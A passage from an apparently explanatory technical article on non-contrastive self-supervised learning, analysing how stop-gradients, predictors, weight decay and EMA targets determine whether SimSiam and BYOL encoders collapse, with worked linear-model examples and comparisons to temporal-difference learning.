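$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T(a,b)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}\big[e^{T(a,b)}\big].$$

The first term is the average score of two views of the same image. The second, the marginal term, is high when embeddings of unrelated images also score highly. A constant encoder gets $1-\log e = 0$. An encoder that sends half the images to one point and half to the opposite point gets $1-\log\frac{e+e^{-1}}{2} \approx 0.57$, so collapse is no longer optimal.

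Sabby and colleagues trained this method on CIFAR-10 with two ResNet-18 encoders, which reached linear-probe accuracies of 88.61% and 88.59%. When they removed the marginal term and kept the alternating updates, both encoders collapsed. When they gave each encoder a trainable predictor during its turn, still without the marginal term, neither collapsed and accuracy recovered.

They found the same pattern in SimSiam, which collapsed without a predictor. When they used the full objective, including the marginal term, it reached 88.43% without a predictor, compared with 89.68% for standard SimSiam.

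In these experiments, either a predictor or a marginal term was enough to prevent collapse, but alternation alone was not. Sabby and colleagues go further and interpret the predictor as an implicit substitute for the marginal term. Their evidence is that estimated mutual information rises during SimSiam and BYOL training. But mutual information would probably rise in any method that learns to tell images apart, so the predictor and the marginal term could still prevent collapse in different ways.

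Their mathematical case for alternation is also limited. They prove that alternating updates approximately improve the objective if the first term is concave in each encoder's weights and the marginal term changes little as those weights change, but they acknowledge that deep networks do not satisfy the concavity condition globally.

Alternation isn't necessary once the loss contains a marginal term. Sabby and colleagues also trained a single encoder on the same objective with ordinary joint updates and no stop-gradient. It scored 88.01% on CIFAR-10 and 57.22% on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.61% and 57.37% for the alternating version's first encoder.

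Chen and He had seen something similar with SwAV, which alternates between sorting images into clusters of roughly equal size and training the encoder to predict the cluster assignments. The equal sizes prevent collapse. Adding a predictor to SwAV lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 65.2%, and removing the stop-gradient made training diverge. An alternating method can thus need a stop-gradient but no predictor, if something else prevents collapse.

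### Where SimSiam departs from alternating minimisation

Chen and He were right that SimSiam holds its targets fixed while it updates the weights, and their runs with stored targets show that it can do so for a whole epoch. But its way of choosing new targets does not fit the alternating scheme once the loss includes the predictor $h$:

$$L_h(\theta,\psi,\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{i,v}\,\big\|h_\psi(f_\theta(v))-\eta_i\big\|^2 .$$

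The targets that minimise this loss are averages of the predictor's outputs, $\mathbb{E}_v[h_\psi(f_\theta(v))]$, but SimSiam uses the encoder's output $f_\theta(v')$ instead. If it followed the alternating scheme and still used a single view in place of the average, the predictor would appear on both sides of the loss. Zhang and colleagues found that training collapses in that case.

In the single-number example, with a total view variance of 1 and $p = 0.9$, the best targets, $0.9\,wm$, give a loss of $0.081\,w^2$. The average of SimSiam's targets, $wm$, gives $0.090\,w^2$, even before counting the noise from using a single view. SimSiam's target update can therefore raise the loss, which a step of alternating minimisation never does. In this example, the encoder doesn't shrink because SimSiam doesn't use the targets that minimise the loss.

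The usual guarantee for alternating minimisation, that every step lowers one shared loss or leaves it unchanged, therefore doesn't apply to SimSiam.

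## Does training with a stop-gradient minimise any loss function?

SimSiam's updates can increase the loss they are computed from, but they might still minimise some other function of the weights. If such a function decreased at every step, its minima would show where training can end. Stop-gradient updates fail a standard test for whether an update rule is the gradient of any function. But an update rule can still make steady progress without being the gradient of a function.

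### The cross-derivative test

An update rule gives each weight a rate of change that depends on all the weights. If these rates are the negative gradient of some smooth loss $L$, the derivative of one weight's rate with respect to another weight is minus a second derivative of $L$. The order of differentiation does not affect second derivatives, so for every pair of weights, the derivative of the first weight's rate with respect to the second must equal the derivative of the second weight's rate with respect to the first. An update rule that fails this test is a non-conservative vector field, which means it is not the gradient of any function.

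The earlier example with one encoder weight $w$ and one predictor weight $p$ is enough to show the failure. Let $a$ be the mean square of a view and $c$ the mean product of two views of the same image, which measures how strongly they are correlated. If we average the stop-gradient derivatives over the data and take steps so small that training becomes a continuous motion, the weights change at the rates

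$$\dot w = pw(c-ap),\qquad \dot p = w^2(c-ap).$$

The two cross-derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \dot w}{\partial p} = cw-2apw,\qquad \frac{\partial \dot p}{\partial w} = 2cw-2apw .$$

They differ by $cw$, which is zero only if the encoder outputs zero or the views are uncorrelated. No loss has this gradient.

We can also see the contradiction by trying to build the loss. Take $a = 1$ and $c = 0.9$, as before, and move from $w = p = 0$ to $w = p = 1$. If we raise $w$ first and then $p$, the rates imply that the loss falls by 0.4. If we raise $p$ first and then $w$, they imply that it rises by 0.05. The change in a function of the weights depends only on where we start and finish, so no such function can have these rates.

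The mismatch comes from the part of the gradient that the stop-gradient discards. That part would add $w(cp-a)$ to $\dot w$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is the missing $cw$. Restoring it makes the update follow the gradient of a loss again, but it also makes $w$ shrink towards zero whatever the value of $p$, as long as the two views differ. Weight decay doesn't remove the mismatch, because it subtracts a multiple of $w$ from $\dot w$ and a multiple of $p$ from $\dot p$, and neither term affects the cross-derivatives.

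Researchers often call the small-step limit of these updates a gradient flow. Ponce and colleagues suggest that "flow" would be more accurate, since the updates don't follow the gradient of any function.

### A quantity that falls anyway

In the same two-weight model, the best predictor for the current encoder is $p = c/a$, and $(c-ap)^2$ measures how far the predictor is from it. This quantity changes at the rate

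$$\frac{d}{dt}(c-ap)^2 = -2aw^2(c-ap)^2 ,$$

which is never positive. So the model has no loss, but it does have a quantity that never increases, and that falls whenever $w$ is non-zero and the predictor is not yet optimal.

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never increases as a system evolves. Every gradient flow has one, its loss, but so do many systems that are not gradient flows. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* lists gradient systems and systems with Lyapunov functions as separate classes. Proving that an update is not a gradient therefore doesn't prove that training wanders or cycles.

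However, the falling quantity in this model is less informative than a loss would be. It does not contain $w$, so it can fall whether or not the run is heading for collapse. The matching loss does contain $w$, but it can rise as the encoder moves away from collapse. If training starts at $w = p = 0.5$, both weights grow to 0.9 and the matching loss rises steadily from 0.044 to 0.077, because larger embeddings leave more room for mismatch between views.

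### BYOL's conjecture and its proof

Grill and colleagues conjectured in the original BYOL paper that BYOL's combined updates to the online and target weights are not gradient descent on any loss. They compared BYOL to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The two networks have opposing objectives, so they do not jointly minimise a single loss. If BYOL has no joint loss either, they argued, there is no prior reason to expect training to end at a minimum of the matching loss, such as a constant output.

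In the two-weight model, BYOL needs a third weight $v$ for the target network, which drifts towards $w$ at a rate $\beta$:

$$\dot w = p(cv-apw),\qquad \dot p = w(cv-apw),\qquad \dot v = \beta(w-v).$$

The cross-derivatives for $w$ and $p$ now agree, because the online network follows the gradient of an ordinary loss when the target is frozen. The cross-derivatives for $p$ and $v$ disagree, because the predictor's rate depends on $v$ with strength $cw$, while the target's rate does not depend on $p$. The conjecture is therefore true in this small case.

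Ponce and colleagues proved a much more general version in their Proposition 3.2. They assume that the loss is half the squared distance plus weight decay, that the encoder and predictor are smooth networks ending in a linear layer, and that neither network outputs zero for all weights and inputs. They compute the mismatch between the two cross-derivatives, which turns out to be an average over the data:

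$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\,J_\theta f_\theta(y)^{\top}\, J_\psi g_\psi(f_\theta(x))\,\big].$$

Here $J_\theta f_\theta(y)$ is the Jacobian of the target with respect to the encoder's weights, and $J_\psi g_\psi(f_\theta(x))$ is the Jacobian of the prediction with respect to the predictor's weights. In the two-weight model these are $y$ and $wx$, and their average product is $cw$. For linear networks with many weights, the mismatch disappears only when the encoder's output for one view is uncorrelated with the other view, in which case a linear predictor can't use that output to predict the target.

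In the proposition, "in general" means that the update is not a gradient except possibly on special datasets for which the mismatch averages out to zero. The proof shows that mixing an arbitrarily small amount of other data into such a dataset is enough to make the mismatch non-zero again, so any exceptions depend on exact coincidences that are unlikely in real data.

Ponce and colleagues present this as a proof of BYOL's conjecture, but the calculation sets the target weights equal to the online weights, as in SimSiam, whereas Grill and colleagues asked about both sets of weights jointly. The published networks also fall slightly outside the assumptions, because they rescale their outputs to unit length and use ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero. Neither difference gives any reason to expect that training minimises some loss function after all, and the three-weight calculation suggests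 that a separate target network adds further asymmetries.

### Does the theory exclude constant encoders?

Proposition 3.1 in the same paper makes the more optimistic claim that the stop-gradient and EMA procedures do not, in general, minimise the original matching objective and, if they converge, do not in general converge to a collapsed solution. The proof in the appendix supports the claim about minimisation but not the claim about collapse.

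The argument adds noise to the target view $y$. In the two-weight model, the stop-gradient rates depend on $a$, the mean square of the input view $x$, and on $c$, but not on the mean square of $y$. Independent noise in $y$ therefore does not move the resting points of stop-gradient training, but it does change the true gradient of the matching objective, which includes the mean square of $y$. Ponce and colleagues use this in a linear model with many weights. They first show that a useful resting point exists for some dataset arbitrarily close to the original. They then add a little noise to $y$, if necessary, to make the true gradient at that point nonzero. Stop-gradient training can thus come to rest at a point that is not a stationary point of the matching objective.

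This shows that useful resting points can exist, but not that training ends at one. Without weight decay, the equations in the appendix still allow training to rest at a constant encoder with a matching predictor on any dataset, including the generic ones that "in general" refers to. Weight decay removes most of these resting points, but a network with all-zero weights stays at rest because its error and its weight decay are both zero. Some of the linear simulations in the same paper end in this all-zero state.

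Because training with a stop-gradient minimises no loss, we can't predict collapse on the grounds that an optimiser should find the global minimum. Training may still collapse, depending on which resting points attract it from ordinary starting weights, and the cross-derivative test does not identify those points.

### A long V-JEPA run

Ponce and colleagues also tested a realistic network. Using V-JEPA's published code, they trained encoders on two large collections of human action videos for 300,000 steps, once with a stop-gradient but no EMA, and once with an EMA target. They recorded the matching loss, the size of each weight update, and how accurately a classifier could recognise actions from the encoder's output.

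| Measurement | Stop-gradient only | EMA target |
|---|---|---|
| Matching loss | Lowest early in training | Lowest early in training |
| Size of the weight updates | Does not tend to zero | Does not tend to zero |
| Classification accuracy | Rises, then falls late in training | Rises, then levels off |

Consistent with the theory, the matching loss reached its lowest value early in training and was higher afterwards, even though the encoders had learned something useful. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest matching loss would have meant keeping a very early one.

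The evidence that the weights never settle is weaker. V-JEPA normally lowers the learning rate gradually during training, but these runs held it at 0.0001 for simplicity. With a fixed learning rate and random batches, even ordinary gradient descent on a well-behaved loss keeps jittering around a minimum, so updates that do not shrink to zero do not show that the underlying dynamics fail to converge. A control run on a method with a true loss would have helped to distinguish this jitter from a real failure to converge. The runs also used the absolute difference between prediction and target, whereas Proposition 3.2 assumes the squared distance.

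The late fall in accuracy with the stop-gradient alone is harder to dismiss, because longer training made the encoder worse at this task. Ponce and colleagues do not establish why, and they caution against generalising to other tasks.

### Temporal-difference learning, an older case

Reinforcement learning has relied on an update of this kind for decades. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value $V(s)$ of a state $s$, which is the total reward an agent can expect from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, TD learning moves $V(s)$ towards $r+\gamma V(s')$. This target contains the network's own estimate, but the update treats the target as a constant, just as a stop-gradient does.

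Sutton, Maei and colleagues (2009), in *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, cite a 1993 paper by Barnard for the observation that TD learning is not true gradient descent. The same test shows why, and *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) uses it for the linear case. Let $V(s) = \theta\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ is a list of features of the state, and write $\phi'$ for the features of the next state. The cross-derivatives for weights $i$ and $j$ differ by

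$$\gamma\,(\phi_i\phi'_j-\phi_j\phi'_i),$$

which usually does not average out to zero when transitions run more often in one direction than the other.

As with SimSiam, following the full gradient can give a worse answer. Sutton and colleagues describe a process that starts in state A and moves with equal probability to B, which always gives a reward of 1, or to C, which always gives a reward of 0. TD learning finds the correct values of 1 for B and 0 for C. Gradient descent on the squared TD error gives B a value of 3/4 and C a value of 1/4, because moving the targets towards the prediction for A halves the total squared error.

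In *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, Liu and Olshevsky (2020) explain why linear TD learning can converge without a loss. They split its average update into two parts. One is half the gradient of a convex function whose minimum is the TD solution. The other moves the weights at right angles to the direction of the solution, so the distance to the solution shrinks just as it would if the gradient part acted alone.

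This guarantee requires that the data come from the policy being evaluated. Sutton and colleagues note that TD learning may fail to converge on data from a different policy, and in a well-known counterexample by Baird the weights grow without limit however small the steps are.

### What training loses without a loss

With a true loss, a falling curve is evidence that the optimiser is making progress on its objective. The curve in stop-gradient training doesn't provide this evidence, because it measures the mismatch between predictions and targets that keep changing. It can fall because the predictions are improving or because the embeddings are shrinking, and it can rise while the encoder improves.

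The usual convergence proof is lost as well. For a smooth loss $L$ that cannot fall below some fixed value, and a small enough step size $\mu$, gradient descent satisfies

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) \le L(\theta_t)-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2 .$$

The total decrease in $L$ is limited, so the gradients must eventually tend to zero. This argument requires that $L$ exists. A true gradient flow also cannot spiral around a resting point, because the linearised system there has only real eigenvalues, a standard property listed in *Adaptive Susceptibility and Heterogeneity in Contagion Models on Networks* (2019). Other update rules can spiral or even loop forever, as Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) warn in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*.

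Convergence then needs a separate proof for each method. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) shows that if the Jacobian of the TD update (its matrix of derivatives) is negative definite, small steps always bring the weights closer to a fixed point. BYOL and SimSiam cannot satisfy a condition of this kind over the whole weight space, because it permits only one fixed point. With the plain squared distance, the all-zero network is a fixed point, so if the condition held, the proof would guarantee collapse.

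Recent work on image generation has had more success. A flow map is a network that learns to move along the path from random noise to an image in a few large steps instead of many small ones. *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues, 2026) trains one with a stop-gradient update that isn't the gradient of any scalar objective, and proves that the correct map is its only stationary point. The paper also compares MeanFlow, a related method, with and without its stop-gradient. On data with a standard deviation of 1, MeanFlow converged to the correct value with the stop-gradient and to about 0.41 without it.

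Shen and colleagues went further and proved that several such updates converge to the correct map in an idealised setting, where training adjusts the map's outputs directly and the network can represent any suitable function. For three of the four objectives they studied, the proof also assumes that an earlier stage of training was perfect. These results depend on the correct map being the only stationary point. For BYOL and SimSiam, constant solutions are also stationary points, so a proof that training always converges would not show that it converges to a useful encoder.

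## How do linear models of BYOL and SimSiam escape collapse?

We can't use a loss function to find where training ends, so we have to follow the weights themselves. Tian and colleagues did this for a linear encoder and predictor, where each multiplies its input by a matrix and the mathematics is manageable. The collapsed solution still exists in their model, but small embeddings grow away from it if the predictor's weights start in the right range and weight decay is weak enough.

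### The flow equations

In the linear model, the online encoder multiplies a view by $W$, the predictor multiplies the result by $W_p$, and the target encoder multiplies the other view by $W_a$. None of them adds a bias, so the online encoder can give every input the same embedding (complete collapse) only by outputting zero, which requires $W = 0$.

We assume the data have mean zero and describe them with two matrices. $X$ is the covariance of each image's average view across images, and measures how much images differ from one another. $X'$ measures how much views of the same image differ. In the two-weight model of the previous section, these matrices are single numbers, with $X = c$ and $X+X' = a$.

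With large batches and very small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\dot W = W_p^\top G-\eta W,\qquad \dot W_p = \alpha_p\,G\,W^\top-\eta W_p,\qquad \dot W_a = \beta(W-W_a),$$
$$\text{where}\quad G = W_aX-W_pW(X+X').$$

Here $\eta$ is the weight decay, $\alpha_p$ is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's, and $\beta$ is how fast the target network follows the online network. SimSiam is the case $W_a = W$.

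The matrix $G$ is the average product of the error (target minus prediction) and the input. It appears in the updates of both the encoder and the predictor, but the encoder's update is also multiplied by the predictor's weights $W_p$, and the predictor's by the encoder's weights $W$. Each therefore changes faster when the other's weights are large.

The shared term also ties their sizes together. If we multiply the first equation by $W^\top$ on the right and the second by $W_p^\top$ on the left, both contain $W_p^\top G W^\top$. Subtracting removes it, and what remains gives Theorem 1:

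$$WW^\top = \alpha_p^{-1}\,W_p^\top W_p+e^{-2\eta t}\,C,$$

where the initial weights determine the constant matrix $C$. With weight decay, the influence of the initial weights fades and the encoder and predictor become balanced. This matters because users keep the encoder and discard the predictor. Balance means that the predictor can't improve the match by growing on its own while the encoder stays small. The result doesn't depend on how the target moves, so it covers both BYOL and SimSiam.

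### Collapse without the stop-gradient

Theorem 2 shows that the linear model collapses if we remove the stop-gradient from SimSiam. Ponce and colleagues give a short proof. Doubling $W$ doubles the prediction, the target and therefore the error, so the optimiser can always reduce the squared error by shrinking the encoder. When it follows the true gradient, the size of $W$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|W\|^2 = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\|W_pWx-Wy\|^2-\eta\|W\|^2 .$$

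Both terms on the right are zero or negative, and weight decay keeps the second negative until $W$ reaches zero. With $a = 1.5$ and $c = 1$, the single encoder weight $w$ shrinks by a factor of at least $e^{0.83t}$ over time $t$, regardless of the predictor.

Ponce and colleagues present this as a version of Theorem 2 without the original assumptions. Their proof allows the two views to come from different distributions. But it still needs positive weight decay, which already guarantees Tian and colleagues' other condition, a positive lower bound on the rate of shrinkage. Without weight decay there is an exception. If all views of an image agree exactly in some direction and the predictor leaves that direction unchanged, the error there is zero and nothing makes the encoder shrink.

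If SimSiam keeps the stop-gradient but drops the predictor, the weights follow $\dot W = -(X'+\eta I)W$ and also shrink to zero, unless some direction is unaffected by both the augmentations and weight decay. Adding a linear predictor changes the path of training and creates nonzero fixed points where the weights can settle instead. It does this without expanding what the online network can represent, since a product of two matrices is still a matrix.

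*Contrasting the landscape of contrastive and non-contrastive learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for data built from sparse hidden features. Without a linear predictor, gradient training on the SimSiam and BYOL losses does not avoid poor minima. The predictor becomes optional if the encoder starts close to the correct solution and training rescales its weights to a fixed scale after every update.

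### Three simplifying assumptions

The flow equations are still hard to solve because every entry of each matrix can affect all the others. Tian and colleagues simplify them with three assumptions.

1. The target weights are a multiple of the online weights, $W_a = \tau W$. In SimSiam $\tau$ is always 1. With an EMA target it falls below 1 when the online weights grow faster than the target can follow.
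2. The data vary equally in all directions, and so do the changes that the augmentations make. In symbols, $X = I$ and $X' = \sigma^2I$, so every direction has $c = 1$ and $a = 1+\sigma^2$.
3. The predictor's matrix is symmetric. It starts symmetric, and a small change to its update equation keeps it so.

The first assumption held fairly well in simulations, where the target and online weights had a correlation of about 0.9 even with a slow target and heavy weight decay. The third also has some support, since the asymmetric part of the predictor vanished in simulations that did not enforce symmetry.

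The second assumption is unrealistic for photographs, which vary far more in some directions than in others. Tian and colleagues show in an appendix that they can instead assume that $X$ and $X'$ have the same eigenvectors and that the initial weights line up with them. Each direction then follows its own copy of the two-weight equations, with its own values of $a$ and $c$. This requires a special starting point, whereas the main argument tries to show that training produces the necessary alignment.

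### Eigenspace alignment

Under the second assumption, the matrix $F = WXW^\top$ is the covariance of the embeddings that enter the predictor, excluding the variation that augmentation adds. Its eigenvectors are the independent directions in which embeddings vary from image to image, and each eigenvalue $s_j$ is the amount of variation in that direction. If the predictor has the same eigenvectors, it scales each direction by the corresponding predictor eigenvalue $p_j$, without mixing directions.

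Two symmetric matrices can share a full set of eigenvectors exactly when the order of multiplication does not matter. The difference $L = FW_p-W_pF$ therefore measures how far they are from alignment. Under the three assumptions it follows

$$\dot L = -LK-KL,\qquad K = a\Big(\frac{\alpha_p}{2}F+W_p^2\Big)-\tau W_p+\frac{3}{2}\eta I .$$

By Theorem 3, if the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ stays above some positive number $\lambda_0$, the size of $L$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda_0t}$. The predictor and the embeddings then align exponentially fast.

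The condition can fail, so Theorem 3 doesn't guarantee alignment from every starting point. For a predictor with positive eigenvalues, the only negative term in $K$ is $-\tau W_p$, which can outweigh the two quadratic terms when both the embeddings and the predictor are small. Heavier weight decay or a smaller $\tau$ makes the condition easier to meet. In simulations with little weight decay or a large $\tau$, the misalignment sometimes grew sharply instead of disappearing.

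Once the eigenvectors match, they stop changing, and the matrix equations split into separate equations for each pair of eigenvalues:

$$\dot p_j = \alpha_ps_j(\tau-ap_j)-\eta p_j,$$
$$\dot s_j = 2p_js_j(\tau-ap_j)-2\eta s_j,$$
$$\dot\tau = \beta(1-\tau)-\tau\,\frac{\dot s_j}{2s_j}.$$

With $s_j = w^2$ and $\tau = 1$, these equations reduce to the two-weight equations, plus weight decay and a separate predictor rate. A single $\tau$ can satisfy the third equation for every pair only if all the embeddings' directions grow at the same relative rate, so the split is an approximation when the target is an EMA and there are several directions.

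### Do real networks show this alignment?

Tian and colleagues tested the prediction by training BYOL for 100 epochs on STL-10. They used a ResNet-18 encoder with a nonlinear projector, an EMA target and a linear predictor. During training they computed $F$ from the embeddings and compared the direction of each of its eigenvectors before and after applying the predictor.

The eigenvectors gradually aligned, whether or not the experimenters forced the predictor to be symmetric. An unconstrained predictor also became more symmetric, and its negative eigenvalues shrank towards zero. Some eigenvalues of $F$ grew while others fell towards zero, so the embeddings gained variation in some directions and lost it in others.

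This is good evidence that alignment can occur in a deep network that breaks the model's assumptions, but weaker evidence that the equations explain why the network avoids collapse. The experiment rescaled embeddings to unit length, while the equations describe the plain squared distance. The comparison is also qualitative, since the model did not predict which eigenvalues would grow or how large they would get.

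### Two starting points, two outcomes

To see how a single direction escapes, take $a = 1.5$ and $c = 1$, with no EMA, no weight decay and equal learning rates. The two weights then change at the rates

$$\dot w = pw(1-1.5p),\qquad \dot p = w^2(1-1.5p).$$

The best predictor is $p = c/a = 0.667$. If $p is positive but smaller than this, the prediction is too small on average. The stop-gradient holds the target fixed, so the encoder and predictor weights both grow to reduce the error. The target then grows too, because the next step computes it with the larger encoder weight. If $p$ is above 0.667, the prediction is too large and both weights shrink.

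The quantity $w^2-p^2$ stays constant throughout, as Theorem 1 requires. This is enough to find where a run ends.

If training starts with $w = 0.5$ and $p = 0.1$, then $w^2-p^2 = 0.24$. Both weights grow until $p$ reaches 0.667, where $w^2 = 0.24+0.444 = 0.684$. The embeddings have become larger, so training has avoided collapse.

If training starts with the same encoder weight but $p = 2$, the constant is $-3.75$ and both weights shrink. By the time $p$ has fallen to 1.94, $w^2$ has fallen to zero, and neither weight can change again. The predictor never gets near 0.667 because its update contains the factor $w^2$, so the update shrinks to zero along with the encoder weight.

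For $w = 0.5$, this calculation gives the whole basin of attraction of the collapsed solutions. Training collapses if $p$ starts at 0.83 or higher, or at $-0.5$ or lower, and escapes collapse if $p$ starts anywhere in between.

In general, Tian and colleagues' solution for one direction without weight decay is

$$s_j(t) = \frac{p_j(t)^2}{\alpha_p}+c_j,\qquad c_j = s_j(0)-\frac{p_j(0)^2}{\alpha_p}.$$

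The formula for $c_j$ in their paper has the opposite sign, which contradicts the first equation at $t = 0$. A positive $c_j$ is sufficient to avoid collapse, because $s_j$ can then never reach zero. It isn't necessary, since a run from $w = 0.1$ and $p = 0.3$ has a negative $c_j$ but still escapes.

A faster predictor shrinks the collapsed basin. With $\alpha_p = 20$, even the bad starting point at $p = 2$ escapes, because the predictor drops to 0.667 before the encoder shrinks to zero, though $w^2$ ends at only 0.072. From the good starting point, $w^2$ ends at 0.272 instead of 0.684, because a fast predictor removes the error before the encoder has grown much. The escape fits the BYOL team's finding that a faster predictor could replace the moving average, and the small final values of $w^2$ suggest why the predictor should not be too fast.

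*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear JEPAs near collapse. For a small encoder, it compares the pull of the target, which makes the encoder grow, with the correction for the size of the encoder's own prediction, which makes it shrink. In the two-weight example, the ratio of the first effect to the second is $c/(ap)$. At $p = 0.1$ the ratio is 6.7, so the encoder grows, and at $p = 2$ it is 0.33, so the encoder shrinks.

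When the encoder is tiny, we can treat the predictor as fixed, because the predictor's rate of change is proportional to the square of the encoder's size, while the encoder's is proportional to the size itself. The encoder therefore grows or shrinks long before the predictor has moved appreciably. The predicted boundary between collapse and learning appeared in experiments with more than 800 training configurations on tabular data.

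### Weight decay makes small weights collapse

Without weight decay, the final size of the embeddings depends partly on the initial weights. Weight decay removes this dependence by bringing every direction to the balanced curve $s_j = p_j^2/\alpha_p$, which in the example means $w = p$ for positive weights. The two equations then reduce to one:

$$\dot p = p^2(c-ap)-\eta p .$$

The first term comes from the prediction error and is proportional to $p^2$ when $p$ is small. Weight decay is proportional to $p$. Close enough to zero, weight decay is therefore always the larger of the two, and the collapsed solution attracts nearby starting points. Setting the rate to zero gives two other resting points:

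$$p_\pm = \frac{c\pm\sqrt{c^2-4a\eta}}{2a}.$$

The smaller one, $p_-$, is unstable and marks the boundary of the collapsed basin, while the larger one, $p_+$, is the stable, useful solution. For $a = 1.5$ and $c = 1$, the formula gives these values on the balanced curve.

| Weight decay $\eta$ | Training collapses if $p$ starts below | Otherwise $p$ ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.657 |
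| 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.612 |
| 0.10 | 0.123 | 0.544 |
| 0.15 | 0.228 | 0.439 |
| Above 0.167 | Always collapses | None |

With weight decay of 0.05, a run that starts at $p = 0.05$ collapses, while one that starts at 0.06 reaches 0.612. If weight decay exceeds $c^2/(4a) = 0.167$, the square root has no real value and the useful solution disappears. Weaker agreement between views lowers this limit. If $c$ fell to 0.5 and $a$ stayed the same, weight decay above 0.042 would always cause collapse.

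The predictor's learning rate does not appear in the balanced equation, so in this model a faster-learning predictor shrinks the collapsed basin only while the weights are still unbalanced.

BYOL and SimSiam normally rescale embeddings to unit length, so the upper limit on weight decay doesn't carry over to them directly. With this rescaling, the gradient of the matching loss grows as the embeddings shrink and can eventually balance weight decay. Bao's analysis of very wide linear networks shows that a stable, useful solution can then appear during training even if none exists at the initial weights. In Bao's CIFAR-10 experiments, SimSiam stayed above chance accuracy with much heavier weight decay than its default of 0.0001.

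Bao also reports that BYOL and SimSiam collapse immediately with the plain squared distance, although the BYOL team's own run without rescaling did not collapse. The exact thresholds in the table come from the linear model, and only the general pattern of competing effects is likely to apply to real networks.

### The EMA target as a rising goal

When the target lags behind the encoder, the best predictor for the current target is $\tau c/a$ instead of $c/a$. If the online weights grow at a steady relative rate $g$, the third decoupled equation settles at

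$$\tau = \frac{\beta}{\beta+g}.$$

Fast growth makes $\tau$ small, which gives the predictor a low goal. As the predictor approaches that goal, growth slows, the target network catches up and the goal rises. This continues until $\tau = 1$. Tian and colleagues call the process an automatic curriculum.

A low initial goal can help because of the alignment condition. Return to the balanced curve with weight decay of 0.05. For one direction, the condition that $K$ be positive becomes

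$$2.25p^2-\tau p+0.075>0 .$$

Without an EMA target, $\tau = 1$ and the condition fails whenever $p$ is between 0.096 and 0.349. A run that starts just above the collapse boundary of 0.054 has to cross this range to reach 0.612, and small misalignments between the predictor and the embeddings can grow as it does.

With $\tau = 0.8$ the condition holds for every $p$, so the predictor can rise to 0.461, the value it approaches at this $\tau$, without losing alignment. If $\tau$ then increases gradually to 1, $p$ rises further to 0.612 and stays out of the range where the condition fails.

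A slow target also has drawbacks, because training takes longer and a smaller $\tau$ enlarges the collapsed basin. Tian and colleagues' conference slides approximate the basin's boundary as $\eta/\tau$, and in the example the exact value rises from 0.054 at $\tau = 1$ to 0.072 at $\tau = 0.8$. Holding $\tau$ fixed exaggerates this effect somewhat, since $\tau$ moves back towards 1 when the weights stop growing. De Melo Costa and colleagues found that, near collapse and with a fixed predictor, the target's speed affects how fast the encoder escapes but not whether it escapes.

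SimSiam trains without an EMA target, so a rising goal isn't always necessary. In the model, it seems to matter most when the predictor is symmetric. This fits Tian and colleagues' finding that, at the usual learning rates, BYOL with a symmetric predictor performed poorly without the EMA.

### What remains true without the three assumptions

Ponce and colleagues revisit the linear model with general covariances, an unconstrained predictor and a target that need not be proportional to the encoder. They assume that embeddings have more coordinates than the inputs, although image embeddings usually have fewer. They also recover Theorem 1's conclusion that weight decay balances the encoder and predictor.

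Their main addition is a description of the resting points, or equilibria. Write $R = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ for the covariance of the input view and $T = \mathbb{E}[yx^\top]$ for the covariance between the two views. If the encoder uses every input direction, $S = W^\top W$ must satisfy

$$(RS+\eta I)(SR+\eta I) = T^\top S\,T .$$

For inputs with $m$ coordinates, this is a system of $m(m+1)/2$ quadratic equations with the same number of unknowns, so in general it has finitely many solutions. Each solution determines the encoder up to a rotation of the embedding space, and the encoder determines the predictor. The EMA procedure has the same equilibria, with the target encoder equal to the online encoder.

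The equation may have no suitable solution for a given dataset, but if weight decay is small enough, Ponce and colleagues' existence result from the previous section applies to some dataset arbitrarily close to it. Useful equilibria are therefore a normal feature of the linear model and do not arise only when the data are perfectly symmetric.

They then claim that these equilibria are, in general, asymptotically stable, meaning that training returns to them after a small disturbance. A disturbed run may, however, return to a different equilibrium in the same family, because rotating the embedding space turns one useful equilibrium into another. More seriously, the claim seems too broad. If the input directions are uncorrelated, each can follow its own two-weight equations, and an equilibrium may have one direction at $p_+$ and another at $p_-$. A slight disturbance of the second direction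 then grows, as in the example. This instability does not arise when every direction is at $p_+$.

The case of a scalar input, where $m = 1$, is easier to check. The encoder is then a vector, and the useful equilibria form two spheres around zero. Their radii are

$$r_\pm = \frac{|c|\pm\sqrt{c^2-4a\eta}}{2a},$$

the same formula that gave $p_-$ and $p_+$ on the balanced curve. The outer sphere is stable and the inner one is not. One of Ponce and colleagues' simulations uses $a = 3$, $c = 2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, exactly twice the values in the worked example, so its radii are also 0.054 and 0.612. Most of the trajectories they plotted reached the outer circle, but one ended at zero.

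The proof that the non-collapsed solution is stable also shows that the collapsed one is stable, so a run that starts close enough to zero will collapse. Stability therefore does not show that training will reach a particular solution, which depends on the size of each basin of attraction and on where the initial weights fall.

Ponce and colleagues therefore ran 10,000 simulations with a scalar input and random data statistics, weight decay and initial weights. Every run converged, but they have no proof that convergence is guaranteed.

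| Procedure | Reached the useful solution | Collapsed to zero |
|---|---|---|
| EMA target | 92.8% | 7.2% |
| Stop-gradient only | 82.0% | 18.0% |

These percentages presumably exclude draws that have no useful solution. Only about half of all draws in the ranges used satisfy $c^2\ge4a\eta$, and the rest would have to collapse. So nearly one stop-gradient run in five ended at zero even though a useful solution existed.

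## Can the predictor be computed instead of trained?

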